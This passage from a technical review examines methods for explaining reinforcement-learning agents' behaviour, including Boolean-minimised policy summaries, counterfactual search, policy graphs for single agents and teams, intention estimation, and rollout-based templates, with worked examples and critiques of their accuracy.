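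Iucci also used the answers for debugging. For an undertrained version of the warehouse robot, one answer was that it speeds up when it is already moving fast and an obstacle is in the critical zone. Anyone who works near the robot would recognise this as dangerous. The answers for the fully trained robot showed a milder problem. When it was moving slowly and no obstacle was near, it kept the same speed instead of accelerating. Iucci suggests changing the reward function to penalise this.

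### Overstatement and understatement

An explanation overstates when it includes situations where the agent does not act (false positives) and understates when it leaves out situations where the agent does (false negatives).

Iucci published how many times the robot took each action in each state, so readers can check the sentence "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" against all 52,233 logged steps.

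| Nearest obstacle | Robot stopped | Robot did something else |
|---|---|---|
| In the critical zone | 4,174 | 4,845 (overstatement) |
| In the warning or safe zone | 3,932 (understatement) | 39,282 |

The robot stopped in only 46% of the steps where the sentence predicts a stop, and 49% of its stops happened in other steps. The sentence reflects a real pattern, since the robot stopped in only 9% of steps outside the critical zone. But "I will stop" sounds like a promise, and a person standing in the critical zone might rely on it.

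The dominant-action rule hides this because it keeps only the most common action in each state, however small its lead. When an obstacle was in the warning zone and the robot was at medium speed, it slowed down 366 times and kept the same speed 363 times, so the rule keeps only "slow down" for this state because of a difference of three steps.

The effect on "why not" answers is worse. The answer given for why the robot did not slow down is that the obstacle was in the safe zone. At medium speed, however, the robot slowed down about as often with the obstacle in the safe zone (30.6% of steps) as in the warning zone (30.3%), so the explanation is essentially false.

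In 65% of logged steps, the robot did not take the dominant action for its state. Iucci warns that Algorithm 3 fails in such cases because it compares the present state with the agent's usual behaviour. People are also most likely to ask why in these cases. The vocabulary is probably part of the problem, since the six predicates leave out the robot's direction and its progress to the goal, both of which have separate components in its reward.

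A different rule would not necessarily help. Boggess and colleagues' adaptation counts a state as a target if the agent ever takes the action there. Iucci's robot stopped at least occasionally in all nine states, so under this rule it would answer "When do you stop?" with "always". Giving the percentages would be more accurate than either rule. The sentence "I stop about half the time when an obstacle is in the critical zone" is hardly longer than the original and would give a worker good reason to stand back.

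### Computing time and length

The computation needed for Boolean minimisation grows quickly with the number of predicates, n. Boggess and colleagues give an upper bound proportional to 3ⁿ / ln n, which rises about 45,000-fold when n goes from 10 to 20.

Reported running times vary widely. In Boggess and colleagues' tests on a laptop, the adapted method answered a "when" question about three robots with six predicates each in 72 milliseconds. With four robots, it had not finished after an hour. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) reports 60 to 120 seconds for just 10 predicates. The programs were different, and the three robots had only 63 recorded states between them, so running time evidently depends on more than the number of predicates. Still, a system with a few dozen predicates could not count on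 producing an exact answer while someone waits.

Even when the computer can find an answer, it may be too long to be useful. For four warehouse robots, Boggess and colleagues' adapted method produced an answer with 12 clauses, which few people could keep in mind. Hayes and Shah's system limits the size of an answer, but shortening an answer can make it less accurate. Dropping a clause joined by "or" leaves out situations where the agent acts, while dropping a condition joined by "and" adds situations where it may not act.

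Tabrez and colleagues, whose team includes Hayes, let the program make this choice deliberately. Their system coaches people, for example by warning someone in a burning building which areas to avoid. It has a list of phrases that each cover some states, and it chooses among them by minimising

Σ cⱼxⱼ + L Σ Σ vₖⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every state i that needs a warning

- xⱼ is 1 if the program uses phrase j, and 0 if it doesn't.
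- cⱼ is the cost of the phrase, such as its length.
- uᵢⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers dangerous state i.
- vₖⱼ is 1 if phrase j also covers state k on the route the person should take.
- L is a large penalty for warning people away from that route.

The condition on the right rules out understatement by requiring a phrase to cover every dangerous state. Overstatement is acceptable unless it affects the recommended route. For example, "The center hallway is on fire" is fine even if only part of the hallway is burning, as long as the best way out goes elsewhere. This preference is sensible for fire warnings, but in a sentence about when a robot inspects parts, overstatement could be the more harmful error, because people might assume the robot had checked parts it had ignored.

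The program found solutions within 50 seconds with nearly 10,000 phrases to choose from, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of phrases. That is a large improvement, but the number of phrases can grow exponentially with the number of basic predicates, because each combination, such as "in the central hallway and holding a fire extinguisher", counts as a separate phrase. With 14 basic predicates, there can be up to 16,383 combinations.

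Tabrez and colleagues asked 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics to rank exact descriptions, looser ones and lists of raw coordinates. In one example, the exact version warned against putting the red and purple cereals in the bin, and the looser one said "cereals". Nine of the 12 said they would choose the looser versions for further tasks. In two simple navigation tasks, the exact descriptions got lower average ratings than the coordinates. The participants judged which message would be most helpful, so the study does not show whether the looser descriptions gave them false beliefs.

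Decision trees, which are flow charts of simple tests, can also keep descriptions short. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) argue in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* that methods with a fixed list of predicates cannot cope with complex tasks. Their program builds 132 features for an 8 × 8 grid by combining the positions of objects, the distances between them and comparisons of those distances. Each branch of the tree uses the most informative feature, and the tree stops growing when further branches add too little. One branch shows that the agent heads straight for the goal if the goal is closer than a particular fuel pod.

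The tree predicted with 78% accuracy which of seven aims the agent was pursuing. Accuracy falls to 44% when every aim counts equally. A short tree therefore describes common behaviour fairly well but often gets rare behaviour wrong, and the user may be asking about the rare behaviour.

Acharya and colleagues also have a partial solution to the problem of unseen situations. They trained a second tree only on attempts simulated with a learned transition model, which can start from any arrangement of the board. Tested on real attempts, this tree predicted the agent's aim with 76% accuracy, almost as well as the tree trained on real data. The transition model also learns from experience, so its simulations are likely to be least reliable in situations unlike any the agent has met.

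### Correlations and reasons

Van der Waa and colleagues object that the method gives correlations between states and actions but does not explain why an agent acts, in terms of rewards or what happens next. Whether this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks when a robot stops wants to know the conditions, and a reliable correlation is a good answer. A mechanic looking for a broken sensor may not care what the robot was trying to achieve either.

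The objection is stronger for "why" questions, where it covers two separate problems. One is that the condition in the answer may have had no influence on the action. Boolean minimisation selects the shortest condition that separates the recorded states, whether or not it is relevant. In Boggess and colleagues' search-and-rescue example, the adapted method answers that a drone rescues a victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and the ground robot does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and are in the answer because of the situations that happened to occur.

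Recording more of the same behaviour may not solve this. If parts arrive only when the feed is on, nobody can tell from the log whether the inspection robot responds to the feed, the part or both. Somebody has to change one condition at a time and see whether the action changes.

The other problem is that changing the state cannot reveal an action's purpose. Even if experiments prove that the robot stops because an obstacle is in the critical zone, the user still doesn't know what stopping is meant to prevent. On this point, van der Waa and colleagues are right that an explanation has to include consequences.

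### The smallest change that changes the action

Several recent methods test how the policy acts in altered versions of the current state, something that a search of recorded states cannot show. They produce counterfactual explanations, which describe how the situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently.

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this exactly for agents whose states consist of separate variables and whose policies involve no chance. They measure the distance between two states as

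d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categories that differ)

The sum runs over numerical variables such as coordinates. Categories, such as colours, count as one step if they differ at all. The search then works outwards from the present state:

1. Ask the policy what it would do in every state one step away.
2. If the action is the same, add that state to the robustness region, the connected set of states in which the agent's choice stays the same, and continue the search from there.
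3. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
4. When the search is finished, report the counterfactuals closest to the start.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested this on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one landmark and drives them to another. In one state, the taxi and the passenger are at the same landmark, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi one tile or moving the passenger to another landmark changes the action. A template could turn this into "I am picking up the passenger because we are in the same place, wherever we are going next." This explanation comes from testing the policy directly, unlike an answer from a log.

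The size of the region shows how stable a decision is. For a state in which the taxi should drive south, the trained agent's region had 125 states. A half-trained agent chose north, the wrong direction, and any change to the state altered its decision. But a small region is not always a bad sign. Picking up a passenger is correct in only a few states, so a region of three states is about right. An untrained agent that drove into a wall at the same landmark had a larger region, of nine states.

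This approach largely removes the problem of unseen combinations, because the policy gives an action for any state the program can construct. But some of the altered states could never follow from the present one, and the distance formula counts a passenger jumping across the city as no bigger a change than the taxi moving one tile. The nearest counterfactual may also lead to a different action from the one the user asked about, so answering "why didn't you turn left?" would need a search that stops only at states where the agent turns left. The method also depends on variables that people understand, because for an agent that sees only pixels, the smallest change might be one slightly darker pixel.

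Exact search takes longer as the robustness region grows. A shorter version stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the nearest counterfactual. It still finds all the smallest changes but does not map the whole region.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested counterfactuals on a larger problem. Self-adaptive systems are programs that adjust to changing conditions. Theirs moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Each state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They compared four methods on 100 states where the choice of action mattered a great deal.

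GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to generate altered states. The three versions of RACCER search for states that the system could reach. They favour states that take few actions to reach, that the policy is likely to lead to and that do not depend on luck. RACCER-Advance searches possible futures, and RACCER-Rewind searches for what could have happened if recent actions had been different.

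| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed, out of 38 | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond, after more than half a day of training | About 26 | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | About 12 | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | About 22 | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | About 23 | 100% |

Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. The fast method sometimes produced impossible ones, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. The others avoided this by searching only reachable states, but took half a minute to three minutes.

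None of the methods came close to a one-sentence answer. Even the best changed about a dozen features at once, so a user could not tell which had made the difference. The comparison also accepted any change of action, and since an action includes the number of bikes, moving seven instead of six would have counted. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users but name such a study as a next step.

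## Describing sequences, teams and intentions with graphs of concept states

The explanations so far deal with what an agent does in one situation at a time. People also ask what the agent will do next, in which order a team of robots does its jobs, or what the agent is working towards. Hayes and Shah's algorithms can't answer these questions because they use only the number of times the agent took each action in each concept state. A policy graph also records where each action led.

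### Building the graph

A program builds a policy graph from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Take each recorded transition, which consists of a state, an action a and the next state.
2. Replace the two states with their concept states, c and c′. These are the nodes of the graph.
3. Count how often each combination of c, a and c′ occurs. Each combination is an edge from c to c′.
4. Divide each count by the number of transitions that start in c.

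P(a, c′ | c) = N(c, a, c′) / N(c)

Suppose an agent crosses a three-by-three board with a forest on the middle tile. It starts at the bottom left, moves up, moves right twice, passing through the forest, and then moves up to the goal. The only predicates are "next to the forest", "in the forest" and "at the goal". Ten identical attempts produce a graph with four edges.

| From | Action | To | Count | Probability |
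|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (no predicate true) | Up | Next to the forest | 10 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Next to the forest | Right | In the forest | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| In the forest | Right | Next to the forest | 10 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Next to the forest | Up | At the goal | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 |

The agent is in the same concept state before and after the forest, so its 20 visits to "next to the forest" split evenly between two edges. Each probability depends on both how often the agent chooses an action and how the environment responds. The edges usually come from counting transitions, but Saulières describes a 2022 method that derives them with Z3, a program for solving logical formulas.

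### Explaining a decision by what follows it

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Abstracted Policy Graphs, which explain a decision by the transitions likely to follow it. They tested the idea in a simulated workshop where the agent makes items out of other items. In one example, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, item 3 requires another item 4, and making something uses up its ingredients. The best plan is to make 4, 3, 4 and then 1. If someone asks why the agent is making the first item 4, the graph shows that the next step turns it into item 3, which the present state doesn't show. The agent makes the second item 4 for a different reason, which is to use it directly in item 1.

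Their program chooses the nodes itself. It needs yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has item 3, and an estimate of the value V(s) of each state.

1. It sorts the recorded transitions by action and throws out any in which the current policy would act differently. This lets it reuse data from training.
2. In each group, it measures the importance of every feature.
3. It splits the group with the most important feature into states where that feature is true and states where it is false.
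4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold, and then counts the transitions between groups.

The importance of a feature f is the size of

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states in which f is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states. In the workshop each extra step costs one point. If states with item 3 are on average three steps closer to the end than states without it, and each kind makes up half the group, the importance is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This is above the threshold of 1 that Topin and Veloso used, so the program splits the group.

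Each node therefore has an exact definition. In an example with eight items, one node covers every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3. In these states, the agent always makes item 1, which requires both. An engineer could check this against the workshop's rules.

Splitting by value is convenient but can hide differences that people care about. In the earlier grid-world example, a safe route and a shortcut past a trap were both worth about 5.3. If the agent's next move is the same on both, the feature that tells them apart has near-zero importance, so the program puts them in one node. Topin and Veloso note that other measures could replace value.

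The graphs stayed small in tests. As the number of possible states rose from 32 to over a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. With 15 items, the program was right about whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time when it sampled 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time when it sampled 80%. The workshop suits the method well because its states are already lists of meaningful yes-or-no features. Camera images would need much more preparation.

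Predictions of later actions were consistently right when making an item always had the same result. When the result depended on chance, accuracy declined steadily as the program looked further ahead. Such a graph assumes that the next node depends only on the present one, but each node combines many states, and the agent's route to a node may affect where it goes next. In the forest board, an extreme case, every recorded attempt goes through the forest, yet in the graph an agent that has just left its starting tile has an even chance of stepping straight to the goal.

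### Describing the nodes in words

Topin and Veloso define each node but don't describe it in a sentence. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds a short description to each node. The program needs a list of predicates from the user and fewer than 500 recorded steps. It groups the raw states before applying the predicates, so a poor list makes the descriptions worse but doesn't change the graph.

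To find the groups, the program trains a decision tree to tell recorded states from artificial ones scattered evenly over the whole range. The boundaries that the tree learns enclose the natural clusters. Cutting the tree at different heights gives larger or smaller graphs, and the program picks the height that minimises the sum of three terms:

- The value error: how far the average value of each node is from the value implied by the nodes that follow it.
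- The average entropy of the actions in a node. Entropy is a measure of unpredictability, and here it is zero if the agent always does the same thing in that node.
- A penalty for each node.

CAPS includes a predicate in a node's description if the predicate is true in more than a preset share of the node's states. Hayes and Shah's method is stricter, and for one node in CartPole it found no description. CAPS described that node as the pole standing up, the cart moving left or right, and the cart being on the left or in the middle. This is better than no description, but the reader learns very little from "moving left or right".

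The program uses "or" to connect predicates that exclude each other, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly". It connects other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" if they are not. This rule is flawed because correlation measures whether two predicates change together, not whether both are true. If each is independently true in 90% of a node's states, both are true in 81% of them, but their correlation is zero, so the program uses "or". If both are true in every state, "and" is right, but the correlation formula divides by zero.

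The graphs can still reveal a strategy that would surprise a newcomer. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand slope, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The graph shows the agent rocking the car back and forth to build speed. Once the car is high on the left slope, the agent mostly stops accelerating, and momentum carries the car to the goal.

McCalmon and colleagues also highlight critical nodes, where the choice of action is supposed to matter most. They pick the 10% of nodes with the lowest average entropy, assuming that an agent is most consistent when a lot is at stake. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent at a traffic light earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red, and nothing else affects its reward. It has learned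 to go left, right or down at random on red, and always to go left on yellow. The entropy rule would highlight yellow, where any action is fine, and miss red, where going up is a serious mistake.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extended CAPS to "why not" questions. At a critical node, the program forces the agent to take the other action, lets the policy continue, and reports how many steps the task then takes and how likely the agent is to fail. These figures come from running the agent, since the graph has no counts for actions the agent never took. The graph also shows both figures for normal behaviour. For example, when the Mountain Car is high on the left slope and moving left slowly, it has about 47 steps to go and no chance of failing. The failure estimates need around 100,000 training samples,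 far more than the graph itself needs.

The choice of nodes limits what a user can learn from a path. In the graph for the card game Blackjack, Liu and colleagues use a single final node, "End of Game", for both wins and losses, so a user who follows the agent's play to that node still cannot tell which is more likely.

### The most probable path for a team

When there are several robots, each node has to describe all of them. Boggess and colleagues, whose 2022 work on "when" questions appears in the previous section, built such a graph for a search-and-rescue team of one drone and two ground robots. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and a ground robot, and removing the obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can put out the fire, but a wall and the obstacle are in the way.

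For each robot, six predicates record whether it detects each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. With three robots, 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations are possible, but only 63 occurred, connected by 577 transitions. A graph of this size is still far too large for a person to read, so the program summarises it by its most probable path from the starting state to one in which all the tasks are complete.

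The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, adds lengths instead of multiplying probabilities, so Boggess and colleagues give each edge the length

length = −log P

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the shortest path is also the most probable. A step with probability 1 has length zero, and less likely steps are longer.

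In the example, the path passes through eight states. The program keeps only the moments when robots complete a task and puts them in a chart. The drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and finally the drone puts out the fire. All the summaries in the tests took less than a second to produce.

However, the most probable path can still be improbable. If each of its seven steps had a probability of 0.8, the whole path would have a probability of 0.8⁷ = 0.21, and the team would leave it in about four out of five attempts. In the tests, the path for a team of five robots had 23 steps, which at 0.8 each would give a probability of about 0.6%. A user who sees only the chart could easily mistake it for a firm plan.

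The order of the tasks may be much more reliable than the path, since a robot that takes a detour can still do its tasks in the same order. But the algorithm compares the probabilities of single paths, so it can choose the wrong order. Suppose one order has a single path with a probability of 0.21, and another has ten paths with a probability of 0.07 each. The second order happens 70% of the time, but the chart shows the first. Simulating many runs on the graph and counting how often each order occurs would avoid this error.

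Boggess and colleagues call their summary sound because every edge in the graph corresponds to at least one recorded decision. However, the agent may never have followed a given path through the graph in full. On the forest board, the path that skips the forest has a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent's real route has 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Dijkstra's algorithm would return a route that the agent never took. Adding a predicate for "has been through the forest" would correct this, but someone must first notice that it is missing.

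### Leaving out what is irrelevant

The team graph also supplies the states for "when", "what" and "why not" questions. To keep out irrelevant conditions, such as the fire and the obstacle in the earlier answer about the rescue, Boggess and colleagues use relevance filters, which are lists based on knowledge of the task. For "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the filters make three changes:

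- They keep only robots that could take part. Here that is all three, because either ground robot can help.
- They keep only the predicates about detecting and rescuing the victim, and drop the four about the fire and the obstacle.
- They count a state as a rescue only if the drone and one of the ground robots carry it out together.

The answer is then that the drone rescues the victim when it and at least one ground robot detect the victim. Without filtering, the answer to "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?" is that it can rescue the victim, move or wait. With filtering, the answer is that it will most likely rescue the victim.

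Dropping predicates also saves time. Without filters, the whole team has n = 3 × 6 = 18 predicates, and the bound on the computation needed for Boolean minimisation, 3ⁿ / ln n, is about 134 million. With filters, n = 3 × 2 = 6 and the bound is about 407, roughly 330,000 times smaller. The measured time fell only 60-fold because the unfiltered case was far from the worst possible. For larger teams, the method produced an answer only with filters.

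| "When" question | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 robots | 72 ms, 4 clauses | 1.2 ms, 4 clauses |
| Search and rescue, 5 robots | No answer within an hour | 74 ms, 10 clauses |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 3.3 s, 12 clauses | 83 ms, 5 clauses |
| Warehouse, 19 robots | No answer within an hour | 3.9 s, 7 clauses |
| Collecting food, 4 robots | 3.6 s, 10 clauses | 1.4 ms, 2 clauses |
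| Collecting food, 9 robots | No answer within an hour | 200 ms, 2 clauses |

The graph for five rescue robots had 839 states, while the one for 19 warehouse robots had only 114, so the number of robots is not the best guide to difficulty.

The filters have a drawback that these figures don't show. Somebody has to tell the program that a rescue takes a drone and a ground robot, and the answer then presents this rule as though it were a finding about the agents. This helps a newcomer who doesn't know the rules. But if the drone had learned a bad habit, such as abandoning victims whenever it detects a fire, the filters would hide it, because they drop the fire from every question about victims. Filtering can also make a state in which the robots rescue the victim look identical to one in which they don't, and the published algorithm has no rule for this case. A developer looking for faults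 would be better off with the longer answers, at least for small teams.

### Teams without a common record

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, published by the same researchers in 2023, deals with questions about the order of events. Like their 2022 method, it was designed for centralised policies, where one joint policy controls the whole team and can access everything the robots observe. Many real teams are decentralised, meaning each robot has its own policy and observes only its surroundings. Without a shared clock, nobody can tell which of two robots finished its own job first.

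Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, represent what is known about the order in a Hasse diagram, a graph with an arrow from one task to another only if the first definitely came earlier. Suppose three robots complete these tasks, with C and D each needing two robots:

- Robot 1: B, then D
- Robot 2: A, then C
- Robot 4: C, then D

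The program goes through each robot's list, adds a node for each new task, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. If the task already has a node, the program adds the robot's name to it. It then removes redundant arrows. For example, Robot 4 began with C, but an arrow from the start to C is unnecessary because A comes before C. In the final graph, A precedes C, both B and C precede D, and the order of B and C remains unknown.

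The program's answers reflect this gap. If a user asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C, the program answers that A must be complete and that B may need to be. If the user asks what happens after C, it answers that D happens and that B may happen. "May" accurately marks the missing information, and few of the earlier systems include anything similar in their answers.

"Must" is harder to justify, because the arrows record the order in which things happened, not whether one task depends on another. If robot 2 does A first because A is closer, the program's answer is still that A must be complete before C. In an emergency, someone who relied on this might wait for A when the robots could have gone straight to C.

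Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with up to nine robots and 19 jobs. In every test, it processed 100 attempts in under a second. For comparison, they also built a separate policy graph for each robot and combined the answers. The table gives the number of conditions in the answers to "when" questions for the largest team in each setting.

| Setting | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions in the combined answers |
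|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 9 robots, 7 jobs | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food, 9 robots, 9 jobs | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, 19 jobs | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors for each other, 7 robots, 6 jobs | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The answers are much shorter than the alternative, but some are still too long to be useful. In the warehouse, the robots work so independently that the program can't establish any order, so its answer lists 153 things that may need to happen first.

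For nine rescue robots, the diagrams had about eight nodes each, compared with 534 for the separate graphs, but each diagram describes one attempt while the 534 nodes cover 100. All 100 diagrams for this team were different, so each accounted for only 1% of attempts. Boggess and colleagues point out that the diagrams fall into only six groups by number of arrows, though two plans with the same number of arrows can be quite different. For teams like this one, a statement such as "the victim comes before the fire in 90 of 100 attempts" would probably be more useful than any single diagram.

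### From sequences to intentions

The user still can't tell from a sequence what the agent is trying to achieve. In Overcooked, a cooking game, two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it to a counter. An agent that picks up a dish could be about to serve soup or clearing the way. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extend the policy graph so that a program can answer "because I want to serve soup" when a user asks why.

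A person first guesses what the agent wants. Each guess, called a desire, consists of a set of concept states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states. For serving soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the counter, and a_d is "interact", the game's command for using whatever is in front of the agent. A quick check of the graph can rule out a guess. If the agent often reaches these states but never takes the action, it doesn't have the desire. One agent failed this test for serving soup, even though it regularly did the cooking in the same kitchen.

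The agent spends most of its time elsewhere, so the program also calculates an intention, I_d(c), the probability that an agent in concept state c will eventually fulfil the desire. In states outside S_d, this is the average over whatever comes next:

I_d(c) = Σ P(a, c′ | c) I_d(c′)

In states inside S_d, the agent may fulfil the desire at once or do something else and perhaps fulfil it later:

I_d(c) = P(a_d | c) + Σ P(a, c′ | c) I_d(c′), summed over actions other than a_d

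For example, suppose an agent carrying soup walks up to the counter 90% of the time and otherwise abandons the soup for good. At the counter, it serves the soup 80% of the time and otherwise wanders back to its earlier state. The program works backwards, giving the counter 0.8 and the earlier state 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Since the agent sometimes wanders back, the counter gains another 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, which raises the earlier state again, and so on. The values settle at about 0.98 for the counter and 0.88 for the earlier state. In practice, the program stops when the additions become tiny, usually below 0.0001.

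The user also sets a commitment threshold, such as 0.5, below which the program does not report an intention. It can then answer three questions:

- What do you intend to do? It lists every desire whose intention is above the threshold.
- How will you do it? It moves repeatedly to the next state with the highest intention, until the agent can fulfil the desire. Another version samples possible futures and reports which succeed and which fail.
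- Why are you taking this action? It calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention. If the expected change is negative, the action may be a gamble, and the program can report the chance of an improvement. If nothing improves any intention, it treats the action as unintentional.

In one recorded state, an agent has a dish and the soup is ready. The answer to "what" is serving soup, with an intention of 0.82. The answer to "how" is to interact, move right, move down and interact again. The answer to "why" is that interacting has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. The plan is clear, but few people would accept the last answer as a reason. A template could turn the same information into "I am filling the dish so that I can serve the soup".

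The "how" answer can be too optimistic because the program chooses the best next state even if it is unlikely. For example, an agent holding a lottery ticket would say it plans to win. Sampling possible futures is less likely to produce this error. The method also can't properly answer "why not" questions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking "why would you" about both actions and comparing the answers, but this doesn't work if the agent rarely or never took the alternative action.

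The graphs were built from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each. For one agent, the program could report an intention 77% of the time, and those intentions had an average 91% probability of being fulfilled. For agents that specialised in serving in another kitchen, it could report an intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game.

The gaps were useful for finding faults. In one game, an agent showed no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots held finished soup, and its partner was passing it onions instead of the dish it needed. Later in the same game, the agent stood next to the counter with soup in its hands but didn't serve it. There was an onion in front of it, a combination that had never occurred in the recorded games. The program couldn't explain the behaviour because the graph had no node for this state, but the gap showed the researchers where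 to look for the fault.

### Does an intention explain anything?

By this definition, an intention is just a probability that something will happen, so a ball rolling downhill would intend to reach the bottom. If a robot nearly always scratches the floor on its way to the charger and somebody lists scratching the floor as a desire, the program will report that the robot intends to do it.

The Overcooked tests included a similar case. An agent that chose every action at random still had high scores for fulfilling its intentions, because it sometimes reached states in which random moves were likely to end in success. In one kitchen it spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states, so a user who also checked how often the program found an intention would not be misled. But the fulfilment score means little on its own, because it is an average over only the states above the threshold. With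 a threshold of 0.5, no agent can score below 0.5. The score also comes from the same graph as the intentions, not from new games.

A further test raises doubts about how well the graphs capture the policy. The researchers built surrogates that choose their actions from the probabilities in the graph. In a kitchen where the agents work in separate areas, the surrogate for one agent lost an average of 108 points, which was the pair's entire score. Adding the partner's location to the predicates brought the score back to normal but left this agent's intention scores much the same. A graph can therefore have good intention scores even when it leaves out something the agent needs to do its job.

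Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that the desires are a person's guesses and that attributing intentions to a program may not be strictly correct. They defend it as practical, since people explain each other's behaviour this way all the time. This defence is reasonable if the purpose is prediction. A person who shares the kitchen with the agent and learns that it is about to serve soup can step aside whether the agent has a goal or only a habit.

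Somebody who wants to know why the agent acts as it does needs to know whether the explanation matches the agent's actual reasoning. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) argues that it should, and that an explanation which doesn't can be worse than none. The paper notes that a mismatch is a particular risk when the explanation comes from a separate model, as it does here. It suggests changing the supposed reason in a hypothetical scenario and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

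In Overcooked, the researchers could move the serving counter to the other side of the kitchen. If the agent carries its soup to the new counter, "because I want to serve soup" is a good explanation. If it goes to the old spot and presses "interact" at a blank wall, it had only learned a route. Both agents could have exactly the same policy graph in the original kitchen, so distinguishing them requires running them in the new one.

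## Predicting and describing the consequences of the agent's behaviour

A policy graph covers only situations the agent has already encountered. Van der Waa and colleagues instead simulate the agent's next steps from its current state and describe the result in words.

When such a system prints "I will reach the goal", the sentence could be a forecast of what will happen or a report of what the agent learned to expect in training. These can differ because an agent may act on a false expectation. A person standing in the robot's way needs a correct forecast, while a developer trying to find out why the robot chose a bad action needs to see what it expected, including any errors.

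### From a rollout to a sentence

The program needs the policy, π, and the transition model, T:

1. Look up the action that the policy picks in the present state.
2. Use T to find the most probable next state, and move there.
3. Repeat until the agent has taken n actions. This gives a rollout, a simulated sequence of states and actions.
4. Translate every state into a concept state with k, and find the outcomes of every action with t.
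5. Fill in a template.

Step 4 produces the path

Path(s, π) = {(c₀, o₀), ..., (cₙ, oₙ)}, where cᵢ = k(sᵢ) and oᵢ = t(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Suppose the agent is on tile (9, 5) of a ten-by-ten board, with the goal at (10, 10), a forest on (9, 7) and a trap on (8, 8). The developer has labelled the goal as good and the forest as bad.

| Tile | Action | True predicates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | Up | None | None |
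| (9, 6) | Up | Next to forest | In the forest (bad) |
| (9, 7) | Up | In forest | None |
| (9, 8) | Up | Next to forest, next to trap | None |
| (9, 9) | Up | None | None |
| (9, 10) | Right | Next to wall | At the goal (good) |

The template lists the most common action, then every situation on the path, then the good and bad outcomes. A completed explanation reads: "For the next 6 actions I will mostly move up. During these actions, I will come across situations where I am next to the forest, in the forest, next to a trap and next to a wall. This will cause me to reach the goal but also to enter the forest."

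This is much more useful than a Q-value. But the template merges the table's rows into one list, so the user can't tell when the agent passes the trap or how long it stays in the forest.

Another template groups the situations by action, so the agent will move up when it is next to the forest, in the forest or next to a trap, and right when it is next to a wall. This sounds like a general rule of the kind Hayes and Shah's system produces, although it describes only six moves. The template's last sentence also mistakenly begins "These actions prevent me from" before listing the good outcomes on the path, so a user would read that the agent's route prevents it from reaching the goal.

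### What the most probable path leaves out

Suppose the agent has to walk ten steps along a row of traps. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, leaves the agent where it was with probability 0.05, and drops it into a trap with probability 0.05. The intended state is always the most probable one, so a rollout that picks the most probable next state at each step shows ten successful moves.

- The agent follows this path exactly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
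- It falls into a trap within ten moves with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.
- In the remaining 25% of cases, it is safe but behind schedule.

So the agent is more likely to end up in a trap than to do what the explanation describes, and the explanation doesn't mention the danger. The function t gives the probability of a trap at each step, but the template takes a list of outcomes, not probabilities, and van der Waa and colleagues don't say how probable an outcome must be to be listed. Any cut-off above 5% would leave the trap off the list at all ten steps.

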